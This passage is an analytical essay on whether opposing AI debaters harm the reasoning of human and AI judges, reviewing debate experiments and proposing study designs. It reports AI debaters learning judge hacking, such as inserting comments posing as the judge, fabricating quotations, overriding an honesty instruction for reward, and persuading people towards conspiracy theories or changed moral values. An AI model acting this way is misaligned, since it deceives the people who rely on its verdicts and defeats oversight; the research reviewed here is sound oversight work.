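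But Liu and colleagues left the other side's words unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. An experiment testing whether two manipulators make each other worse has to let them respond to each other, even if the two debates then differ in more than one way. Liu and colleagues also kept only the rewritten debates that moved at least one AI judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This is a sensible way to find tactics that win, but it would probably exclude a tactic that makes judges worse without helping either side.

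Each advocate should argue for the right answer half the time and speak first half the time. The cases should be realistic but invented, because deliberately frightening real patients about their treatment would be wrong. Liu and colleagues left out stories about serious crimes for a similar reason. But people may care less about an invented knee problem, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of fear.

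Accuracy would be the main outcome, and d′ and the criterion would show what kind of damage occurred. The tests for damage and compounding compare two groups at a time. The test for superadditive damage uses four groups and requires a(A) + a(B) − a₀ − a(AB) to be above zero, where a₀ is accuracy with no advocate, and a(A), a(B) and a(AB) are accuracy with A only, B only and both.

Researchers would run the tests separately for the honest and manipulative versions, using the same no-advocate group for both.

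### How many people it takes

Suppose each person gives one verdict, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, where p̄ is their average and n is the number of people per group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

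Testing for damage takes about 330 people per group if accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. Testing for compounding takes more people, because those who hear both advocates must be significantly less accurate than those who hear either one alone. If the difference is 10 points in both comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting both requires about 410 people per group.

The test for superadditive damage involves four groups, and each adds its own uncertainty. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (2025) gives a formula for two groups that adds up their variances. Extending it to four, with accuracy around 70% in each, gives:

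n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 660

That is 660 people per group, or 2,640 across the four groups, which is four times the total of 660 needed to compare two groups. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) gives the same multiple for cases where one factor has an effect only in the presence of another. For example, an advocate might lower the judge's score by 10 points when a rival is present and have no effect otherwise.

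With all eight groups, the experiment needs 5,280 people. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a right answer. At those rates the experiment would cost about $25,600 before fees, which is affordable. But 15 minutes may be too short for anyone to tire, and a two-hour version at the same hourly rate would cost around $190,000.

Smaller effects quickly become impractical to detect, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting 5 points of superadditive damage would take more than 10,000 people in four groups. In the example above, detecting a 3-point loss from reading the neutral text would take about 3,400 people per group.

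Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate. When they pooled four tactics, they detected an average shift of 8.6 points towards the manipulated side. Their estimates for the separate tactics were about as large, at 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant because so few people had seen each tactic.

Medical researchers meet the same difficulty with drug combinations. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* (2011) reports that if two drugs contribute about equally, it can take eight times as many patients to show that each one works as to show that the combination does. By the same logic, a study would need far fewer judges to find out whether two advocates together harm judges' reasoning than to find out how much of the harm comes from each.

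A significant result is also less likely to be real if the experiment was too small. If Liu and colleagues' 369 people had been split evenly among four groups, the chance of detecting 10 points of superadditive damage would have been about 18%. If one in five hypotheses of this kind is true, slightly fewer than half of the significant results from such experiments would be real, compared with 80% if every experiment had enough people. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis in which 8 of 41 findings about interactions held up when other researchers repeated the studies, compared with 48 of 90 other findings.

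Even a significant result needs careful interpretation because of the scale problem described earlier. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* advises against interpreting an interaction that is smaller than the smallest of the separate effects. By this rule, the interaction is too small to interpret for the earlier patient whose accuracy fell from 84.1% to 69.1% and then to 50%. His d′ falls from 2 to 1 to 0, which is no interaction. The patient who lost track only when both advocates spoke is a borderline case.

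Excluding inattentive participants could also hide damage to judgment. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people for failing questions about the story or for reading faster than 400 words a minute. This is normal practice, but the people who skim or forget the story may be the ones a debate has overwhelmed. Researchers should therefore count everyone in the group they started in, and report the results without inattentive people only as a secondary check.

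### Several verdicts from each person

Asking each person for ten verdicts would save a lot of money. Ten verdicts from one person give less information than ten from different people, because some people are better judges than others. If one person's results correlate at 0.2, ten of them give as much information as about 3.6 independent ones, so comparing two groups would take about 93 people per group instead of 330.

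But the first debate may affect the second. A judge who has just spotted an emotional appeal will look out for the next one, and a judge tired from three debates will hear the fourth differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment that avoided this by giving each person only one debate. The problem is worse in a study of damage, because fatigue and growing distrust are part of what the researchers want to measure. If someone hears two honest advocates after two manipulative ones, the manipulation may lower the scores for both debates and make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

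Repeated verdicts let a researcher measure each judge's discrimination separately, which single verdicts don't allow. Suppose half the judges behave like Judge 3, and the other half lean just as far towards physiotherapy, so they pick surgery in 63 of the 100 cases where it is better and in 5 of the 100 where it isn't. Each judge has a d′ of 1.98. If a researcher takes one verdict from each and pools them, the group picks surgery 79% of the time when it is better and 21% of the time when it isn't. That gives a d′ of 1.61, so the group seems to discriminate worse than any of its members.

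The lost accuracy counts as damage whatever its cause. But the remedy would be to correct each judge's lean, and nobody could infer that from the pooled figures. A sensible compromise is to collect one verdict from each person in the main experiment, and to give a smaller number of people ten cases each, all in the same condition, to measure how much individual leans vary.

Adding people can't make up for having too few cases. If all 5,280 people judge the same knee, the result might depend on something peculiar to that knee. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgments but had only 19 tasks, so they calculated their uncertainty by task instead of treating every judgment as independent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that ignoring such correlations makes results look more certain than they are. Using 60 or more cases, and putting every case in all eight groups, would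 prevent a few easy cases from making any group look good.

### AI judges

AI judges are cheaper still. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 for 1,000 judgments from language models released in 2026. At those prices, 5,280 verdicts would cost less than $40, although judging long debates would cost more than judging the short answers they tested. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI.

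Unlike a person, an AI judge can also begin each debate with no memory of the last one, so researchers can show it all eight versions of a case and see which change altered the verdict.

A judge that starts afresh each time is convenient, but it can't tire over a morning or recover after a break. AI judges do respond to emotional language. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, accuracy fell from 99% to 42% for a typical model among those that return only probabilities. But this doesn't show that the models went through anything like fear followed by relief, so it is weak evidence about whether people would react the same way. In the experiments that used both people and AI judges, debate affected the two differently.

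A set of 660 verdicts from one model mostly shows how consistent that model is, so it is not equivalent to verdicts from 660 people. Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to fail on the same questions. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, nearly the same prompts changed the verdicts of ordinary language models and of the models that return only probabilities, with a correlation of 0.95.

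AI judges are probably most useful for preparing the human experiment. They could screen hundreds of cases and discard those where the manipulative speeches accidentally gave away the answer or changed a fact. Keeping only the debates that lower an AI judge's accuracy would be riskier, because this might throw out debates that exhaust or upset people. Researchers could guard against this by using AI judges to choose half the debates and choosing the other half at random.

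## What experiments on AI debate show

Nobody has run the eight-group experiment, but several teams have run parts of it. Judges usually did at least as well with two advocates as with one, which mostly counts against compounding. However, the debates were short, and few of the advocates were trying to mislead anyone.

Early results were mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters that could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate helped less reliably when the debaters had no such advantage.

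### Two advocates compared with one

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each person gave an answer, questioned either two AI advocates or one, and then answered again. A lone advocate argued for the right answer half the time. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

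People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard two advocates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard one. If the two advocates had only cancelled each other out, accuracy would have stayed at about 63%, so people probably learned something from the debates.

When a lone advocate argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, it changed that person's mind in about half of 140 sessions. Among people with mainstream views, right answers became wrong in 22.9% of sessions with one advocate and 8.6% of debates. Wrong answers became right in about 15.5% of sessions of either kind, so debate's advantage over consultancy for this group came entirely from people keeping right answers they already had. Sceptics also did better with two advocates (69.0%) than with one (64.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

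Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one advocate. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar comparison. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and chose human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides in turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who heard the debate. Among those who heard only one advocate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident.

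The rise in accuracy from 41% to 57.6% after debate is hard to interpret, because accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had confused everyone into guessing. Only the last 7.6 points require something better than guessing, and with about 90 people in the group, a difference that size could be due to chance. The difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could also be due to chance.

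But another group in the same experiment read debates before discussing them with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, whereas guessing would have lowered it toward 50%. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Still, when they combined the two groups, about 61% of people were right after the debate, which is more than guessing would explain.

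Judges also seemed to know when they had understood. Those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Confused judges could not have told their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

People who read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the claim they had read about. Their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, but there was no sign that the debate harmed their thinking about questions it hadn't covered.

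These experiments had little room to detect damage, though, because judges who start at around 50% have almost no accuracy to lose. Rahman and colleagues' judges started about 13 points above chance, so their experiment is the better evidence that two advocates did no harm. The knee patient would start at 84%, so confusion could reduce his accuracy much more.

### A manipulative style on one side

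None of those advocates had instructions to exploit the judge's biases. In four of Liu and colleagues' 68 detective-story debates, both sides also argued normally. In the other 64, one side used one of four tactics:

- anchoring, by returning again and again to facts from its opening speech;
- verbosity, by using more words and an extra supporting reason;
- jargon, by using legal or technical language;
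- fallacies, such as misrepresenting the other side's argument.

The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them. That shift would make verdicts more accurate when the honest side used the tactics and less accurate when the other side did. Overall, the published counts imply that about 51.5% of judges were right, with or without manipulation.

That result is much less reassuring than it sounds, because guessing between two suspects gives 50%. The judges who read the ordinary debates were already close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. The experiment shows that manipulation can win votes despite an opponent, but it couldn't have shown much damage even if the tactics were very damaging.

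Speaking order seemed to matter more than manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The difference was larger in the ordinary debates, at 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues call this a first-speaker advantage, but differences between the stories could also explain it. They used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each one. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. The innocent suspects were also the ones whom earlier readers of the stories had most often suspected. Researchers would need to run each story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

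The same manipulative tactic might also fail to cancel out when both speakers use it, because it seemed to help only the second speaker. In the ordinary debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a manipulative tactic and 50% when the second speaker did. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this pattern could be due to chance.

Judges were poor at noticing the manipulation. After a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed biased debating, compared with 49% after an ordinary one. That difference corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.17, barely better than guessing. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% named the tactic.

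People who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than everyone else did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). Distrusting a manipulative advocate doesn't tell a judge whether that advocate is right. Like Levett and Kovera's jurors, these people became more sceptical but no more discerning.

What judges paid attention to may matter more. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Looking for physical evidence may have helped them, or some stories may have had more useful physical evidence. Giving half of the judges a checklist that directs them to such evidence would help distinguish between these explanations.

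### Several judges instead of one

If two advocates add noise to each judge's reasoning, several judges might average it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this by grouping people's separate verdicts into small panels and counting the votes. Panel accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

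Some of this is arithmetic, since if three judges are each right 61% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 66% of the time. In the earlier example with noisy pushes, the two advocates lowered a judge's accuracy from 84.1% to 71.8%. A majority vote among three such judges would be right 80.6% of the time, compared with 93.2% for three judges who had heard no advocates.

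Voting can't correct an error that most judges share. Suppose the physiotherapy advocate tells a story so moving that only 40% of judges choose surgery when surgery is better. A majority of three judges would then choose surgery only 35% of the time, and a majority of a larger panel would choose it even less often.

Discussion didn't significantly improve people's accuracy any further. After reading a debate, groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other people discussed the debate with two AI models that each argued for one of the answers, so in effect they heard two opposing advocates twice. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the first round and to 57.1% after the second. Neither gain was significant, but hearing more opposing arguments did no obvious harm.

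When three copies of the same AI model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In such panels, a model that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a model that alone held the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone wrong judges gave way more often than lone right ones. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

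### AI judges that lost accuracy

The same research provides the clearest case of damage so far, in AI judges. The researchers asked each model which claim was true, showed it a debate and asked again. Because they had not told these models what to believe, most of them started with high accuracy:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
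| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma-3-4B, a small model, lost its entire advantage over guessing. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, so a judge that always chose the debater in the same position would score 50%. Gemma's score is consistent with a judge that had started choosing by position, or for a similar reason, and was ignoring the arguments.

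It is unknown whether the second advocate added to this damage, because Claude Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge that the researchers also tested with a single advocate. Its accuracy fell by 7.8 points with one advocate and by 6.3 points with two, but only the drop with one advocate was statistically significant. At face value, the two advocates partly cancelled each other out, since together they lowered accuracy slightly less than one did alone.

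The people started near 50% and most of the models started above 80%, so the models' scores had much further to fall. This difference makes it hard to conclude that people handle debate better than AI models do. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, well-informed people might gain as little as the models did.

The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic unless the debate gave them a strong reason to change it. With debate, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 judges fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures may partly measure how strictly each model sticks to an assigned role.

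### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent is useful. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic then either agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike most debaters in these experiments, the critic never had to argue for something it thought was false.

In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard both the critic and the defence than when it heard only the defence. The critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two pairings. Letting the two sides rebut each other did not raise the judge's score beyond what the critic's opening statement had achieved.

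The critic helped only in the pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined in. These judges summarised the criticism instead of testing it.

Damage could plausibly compound this way. The knee patient might check the surgery advocate's figures if nobody else were there to do it, but stop once the physiotherapy advocate arrives. However, the judges' scores did not fall even in these two pairings, so the critics' information may have made up for the lost checking. The explanation is also still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairings. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added maths problems and concluded that the judge has to be above some threshold of capability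 for debate to help. Gemma's collapse would fit that conclusion too.

### Training debaters against a judge

Most debaters in these studies were told to argue a side but were not trained against the judge. Such training can lead to judge hacking, in which a model wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems. A weaker, fixed model judged the solutions, and the solver earned more reward the more often the judge accepted its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected a solution.

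Without a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation fell steadily. The solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answers. Perhaps more importantly, its accuracy stayed near the peak instead of declining. An opponent therefore kept this judge checking, whereas some of Elasky and colleagues' judges checked less when an opponent was present.

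The benefit depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although at 150 the critic began to use bold text and emphatic language. The researchers think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default.

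A limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Even without that problem, it may be hard to convince the judge of the truth. In a separate test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when the researchers rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

The DeepMind paper contrasts these results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier maths problems in 2026. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and judge hacking got worse. Training can therefore improve the solver's answers while making the judge's verdicts worse. A company that only wants a better solver might accept that, but the knee patient couldn't, because he has to act on the verdict.

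In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, then favoured those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, doing this without a critic increased the judge's approval of the solutions but made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, and letting the solver reply raised accuracy further.

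More debate didn't always help. On formal mathematical proofs, the reply lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to side with the solver. The experiments covered only 28 questions, but they suggest that the best number of rounds depends on the task.

The two groups got different results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from choosing the most effective criticisms, though it says its method may have put too little pressure on the solver to show what a better critic could do. The DeepMind researchers found that critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. If an untrained critic were good enough, developers wouldn't have to teach it to win, which would remove one cause of escalation.

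### When both sides behave badly

The DeepMind researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, it escalated too, using capital letters, bold text and accusations against the critic.

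This judge's correlation held up best when both sides spoke and the solver could reply, next best with a critic and no reply, and worst with the solver alone. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that damage from two dishonest advocates compounds, because the verdicts improved even though the extra round made the rhetoric uglier. Perhaps the reply contained enough real mathematics to outweigh the rhetoric. The judge seemed to pay more attention to mathematical details once it had both accounts.

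In another experiment with this weakened judge, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing two manipulative advocates, though the judge was an AI.

The judge did worse than in debates without these instructions, while the solver's peak accuracy was about the same. But the solver gradually learned to ignore its instructions, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing it. So for much of the training, only the critic was misleading the judge. The result shows that a dishonest critic can damage verdicts, but it isn't evidence that two manipulators do more damage than one.

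A preliminary run gives a faint hint in the other direction. Judge hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions shown side by side than when it saw one at a time. Neither solver could criticise the other, so competition without rebuttal may be worse than no competition, at least for this judge. However, the two solutions could have given the same answer, so the solvers weren't necessarily opposing advocates.

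The judge's verdicts got worse only because the debaters became better at finding its weaknesses. The judge itself never changed, so exhaustion and upset played no part.

### Correcting a false belief afterwards

A judge might recover from one persuader when another arrives later. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1.

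Costello and colleagues then told the people in the first group that the AI had misled them, and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The same procedure with a standard version of GPT-4o left belief 3.2 points below its starting level. Since 91% of the theories were false, people ended up closer to the truth than they started.

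So people could still respond to a correction after one deceptive conversation. But the correction came with an admission from the researchers that the first AI had been deceiving people, which is an advantage no debater has. If the physiotherapy advocate says the surgery advocate is lying, the patient has to work out for himself whether to believe it.

The people may also have become more sceptical instead of better at judging evidence. Only about 2% of the theories were true, so either change would produce almost the same results. To tell them apart, researchers could correct a conversation that mixed true claims with false ones, then see which claims people still believed.

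When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, but it remained about as good at arguing against them. This suggests that a truthfulness rule could provide some of the protection people hope to get from an opposing persuader.

Training might override such a rule, though. The DeepMind researchers told one version of their critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. But the critic got more reward for attacking those solutions, so it learned to attack them. By late in training, it behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest case against the solver.

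### What remains untested

No experiment described here had two AI advocates manipulate the same human judge. Researchers who adapted Liu and colleagues' debates to test this would need easier stories, because if people can't identify the culprit in an ordinary debate, manipulation can't make their judgment much worse.

Long debates are also untested. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* contained at most about 600 words, and Liu and colleagues' contained roughly 600 to 830. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes. None resembles a two-hour debate between advocates who can each produce a 294-word reply in under a second. The DeepMind experiments limited the critic's words because debate training went wrong without a limit. Much of the evidence for debate therefore comes from conditions that would prevent overload, one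 of the more likely causes of damage.

The human judges also faced fairly ordinary persuaders, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, and neither had been trained to win debates in front of these judges. A person who can resist them for a few minutes might not resist a system that has practised on thousands of similar people.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to find out whether the gap between judge and solver matters. He trained two small models to solve maths problems for a range of AI judges, without any debate. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the answers became less accurate. The models fooled judges more when the judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But with only 12 combinations of solver and judge, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the judge's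 ability from that of the gap. In ten of the combinations, the judge was larger than the solver, the reverse of a person judging a much more capable AI.

If how well a judge copes depends on the judge's own ability, we could use experiments with current models to estimate roughly how well people will cope with stronger ones. If it depends instead on the gap in ability between the advocates and the judge, those experiments will underestimate the damage, because the advocates will keep improving much faster than the people who judge them.

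## Moral questions with no answer key

Most measures of damage described so far depend on knowing which verdict was right, but many moral questions have no answer that everyone accepts.

Suppose the knee patient's father can no longer live alone. The patient once promised never to put him in a care home, but if his father moves in with him, the patient's wife will have to do much of the caring. The patient asks one AI system to argue for the care home and another to argue for having his father move in. Some of the questions they address have a right answer, such as how much the home costs, but there is no right answer to how much his promise should count against his wife's exhaustion.

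### When the standard changes but the verdict doesn't

Two advocates could change how the patient weighs moral considerations without changing what he decides. Suppose he gives keeping a promise a weight of 0.7 and his family's wellbeing a weight of 0.3. Taking his father in scores +1 for the promise and −0.5 for wellbeing:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

The total is above zero, so he takes his father in. If the care-home advocate shifts his weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the total falls to 0.1 and he still takes his father in. But next month he has to decide whether to keep a promise to a friend that would burden his family more, at −0.8 instead of −0.5. He would have kept it with his old weights (0.46), but he breaks it with the new ones (−0.08).

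The advocates might also discredit each other's standards. The care-home advocate argues that a promise made in an emotional moment doesn't bind anyone. Its rival argues that it is cold to decide an old man's last years by adding up who will be happier. If both succeed and both original weights halve, the total is about 0.28. The verdict is the same again, but something as minor as a bad night's sleep could now change it. After hearing only one advocate, the judge would still have trusted one standard. This would be a moral version of compounding, though none of the experiments described here tested for it.

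Some evidence suggests that a single chatbot can change moral standards more than it changes decisions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and how severely they would punish each act. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness when it was below.

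The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The changes lasted: two weeks later the ratings were 6.8 and 4.7. Punishment ratings moved less consistently. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the other one, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people hadn't noticed its influence.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something a second time, which would produce the same pattern. The control conversations wouldn't have revealed this drift, because their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the study is small and needs repeating.

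People's standards may also depend on who is in the conversation. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who disagreed with a human group about a moral decision appealed to empathy, while people who disagreed with an AI tried to be more rational. If talking to any AI has this effect, two AI advocates would both lead the patient to try to be more rational, whichever option each defended, so their effects would not cancel.

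### Whether human values fail on unusual inputs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that human values could go wrong much as machine-learning systems do. These systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. For instance, changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see may make image software mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Dai suspects that people, too, behave sensibly only within a small range of situations and often badly outside it.

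He gives the example of a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. The player has to decide whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether it matters if she saves it first or never intends to resume it, but hardly anyone's upbringing prepares them to answer such questions.

An AI that wanted to change someone's values could search for arguments that the person would misjudge. Dai points out that this is relatively easy to learn, because the AI can check whether it persuaded the person. Teaching an AI to protect someone is harder, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful discussion. He also thinks that AIs serving people with simple values will have an advantage over those serving people with complicated values and moral doubts.

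One reply was that people can reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when an argument is misleading them. Dai partly agreed, because intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and the confusion we feel when they disagree is a useful warning. He thinks this often protects people from human manipulators but may have failed with cults and Nazism.

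But he doubts it would hold up against a much more powerful persuader. Both kinds of thinking can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. It is also unclear what a person should do after noticing a conflict between the two. The warning may be even less useful in a debate, because two good advocates on a hard question should leave almost anyone feeling torn.

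Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection. People might reason their way to a grand theory of society that justifies killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and instinct is what would make them object. Dai answered that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted far outside it, as with the creatures in the game. He later suggested using instinct and reflection as safety checks on each other.

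A more basic objection was that a person's values can't be wrong by their own standard. If someone has an arbitrary preference about a very strange situation, it isn't obvious what would make that preference a mistake. Dai had no definitive answer, but he thinks some values are less arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child, or can justify philosophically, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. This distinction helps with extreme cases but not much with the patient, because his new weights came from an argument, and people also use arguments to justify the values they are proudest of.

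People may recognise an input that corrupted their values only years later, and others may recognise it sooner. A man may realise at fifty that he wasted his twenties in a cult, and his sister may have seen it at the time. So it seems too quick to say, as someone else suggested, that the problem is either hopeless because people can never recognise such inputs, or solved because recognising them makes people immune.

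All of this can happen even when an AI means well. Dai warns that an AI sincerely trying to help could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. For instance, an AI trained on philosophers' grades would learn to convince philosophers even when it was wrong. An opponent might catch the mistake, but if the same philosophers graded the opponent, it may share the first AI's false assumption. The patient will then hear two well-meaning advocates who never question that assumption.

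### Damage or moral growth

Suppose the patient leaves the debate about his father badly shaken. That morning he was sure he had to keep his promise, and now he doesn't know what he owes anyone.

The care-home advocate may have asked the man who would wash his father on weekday mornings, making him realise that he had been relying on his wife's time to keep his promise. Most people would call his uncertainty moral growth, because it comes from noticing someone he had left out. Or the advocate may have put thirty invented cases to him until no rule about promises seemed to hold, and he concluded that promises don't matter, which looks more like damage.

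He might feel equally lost either way. For the facts about care homes, we can tell justified uncertainty from confusion and blanket distrust by seeing how a person responds to new evidence. This works less well for values, because people may have to pass through confusion to reach a better view. An eighteenth-century slave owner who read a former slave's memoir might have spent months unable to say what he believed. During those months, he would have done worse on a test of whether he could apply his principles consistently than he would have before reading the book.

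How someone's mind changed may matter more than how certain they are afterwards. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes between being convinced by an adviser's reasons, which can help a person grow, and deferring to the adviser, which can prevent or even reverse that growth. In one of its studies, 663 people in the UK considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone who has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 should sell it online for $300 instead. An AI then recommended the selfish option, giving some people good reasons, some no reasons, and some absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

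A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Adding good reasons did not move them significantly further, and adding absurd reasons pushed them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. The published averages imply that a recommendation with good reasons moved people about 10 points, so the reasons may have helped a little.

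A second advocate might reduce this kind of deference, because the patient can't follow two opposite recommendations and has to choose between them somehow. Debate is better for his moral growth than a single adviser if he chooses based on the content of the arguments, but he is still deferring if he picks whichever advocate sounds wiser.

### Tests that need no right answer

Researchers can still detect some damage without knowing what the patient should do about his father. They can test whether he remembers the facts or can find a flaw planted in an unrelated study.

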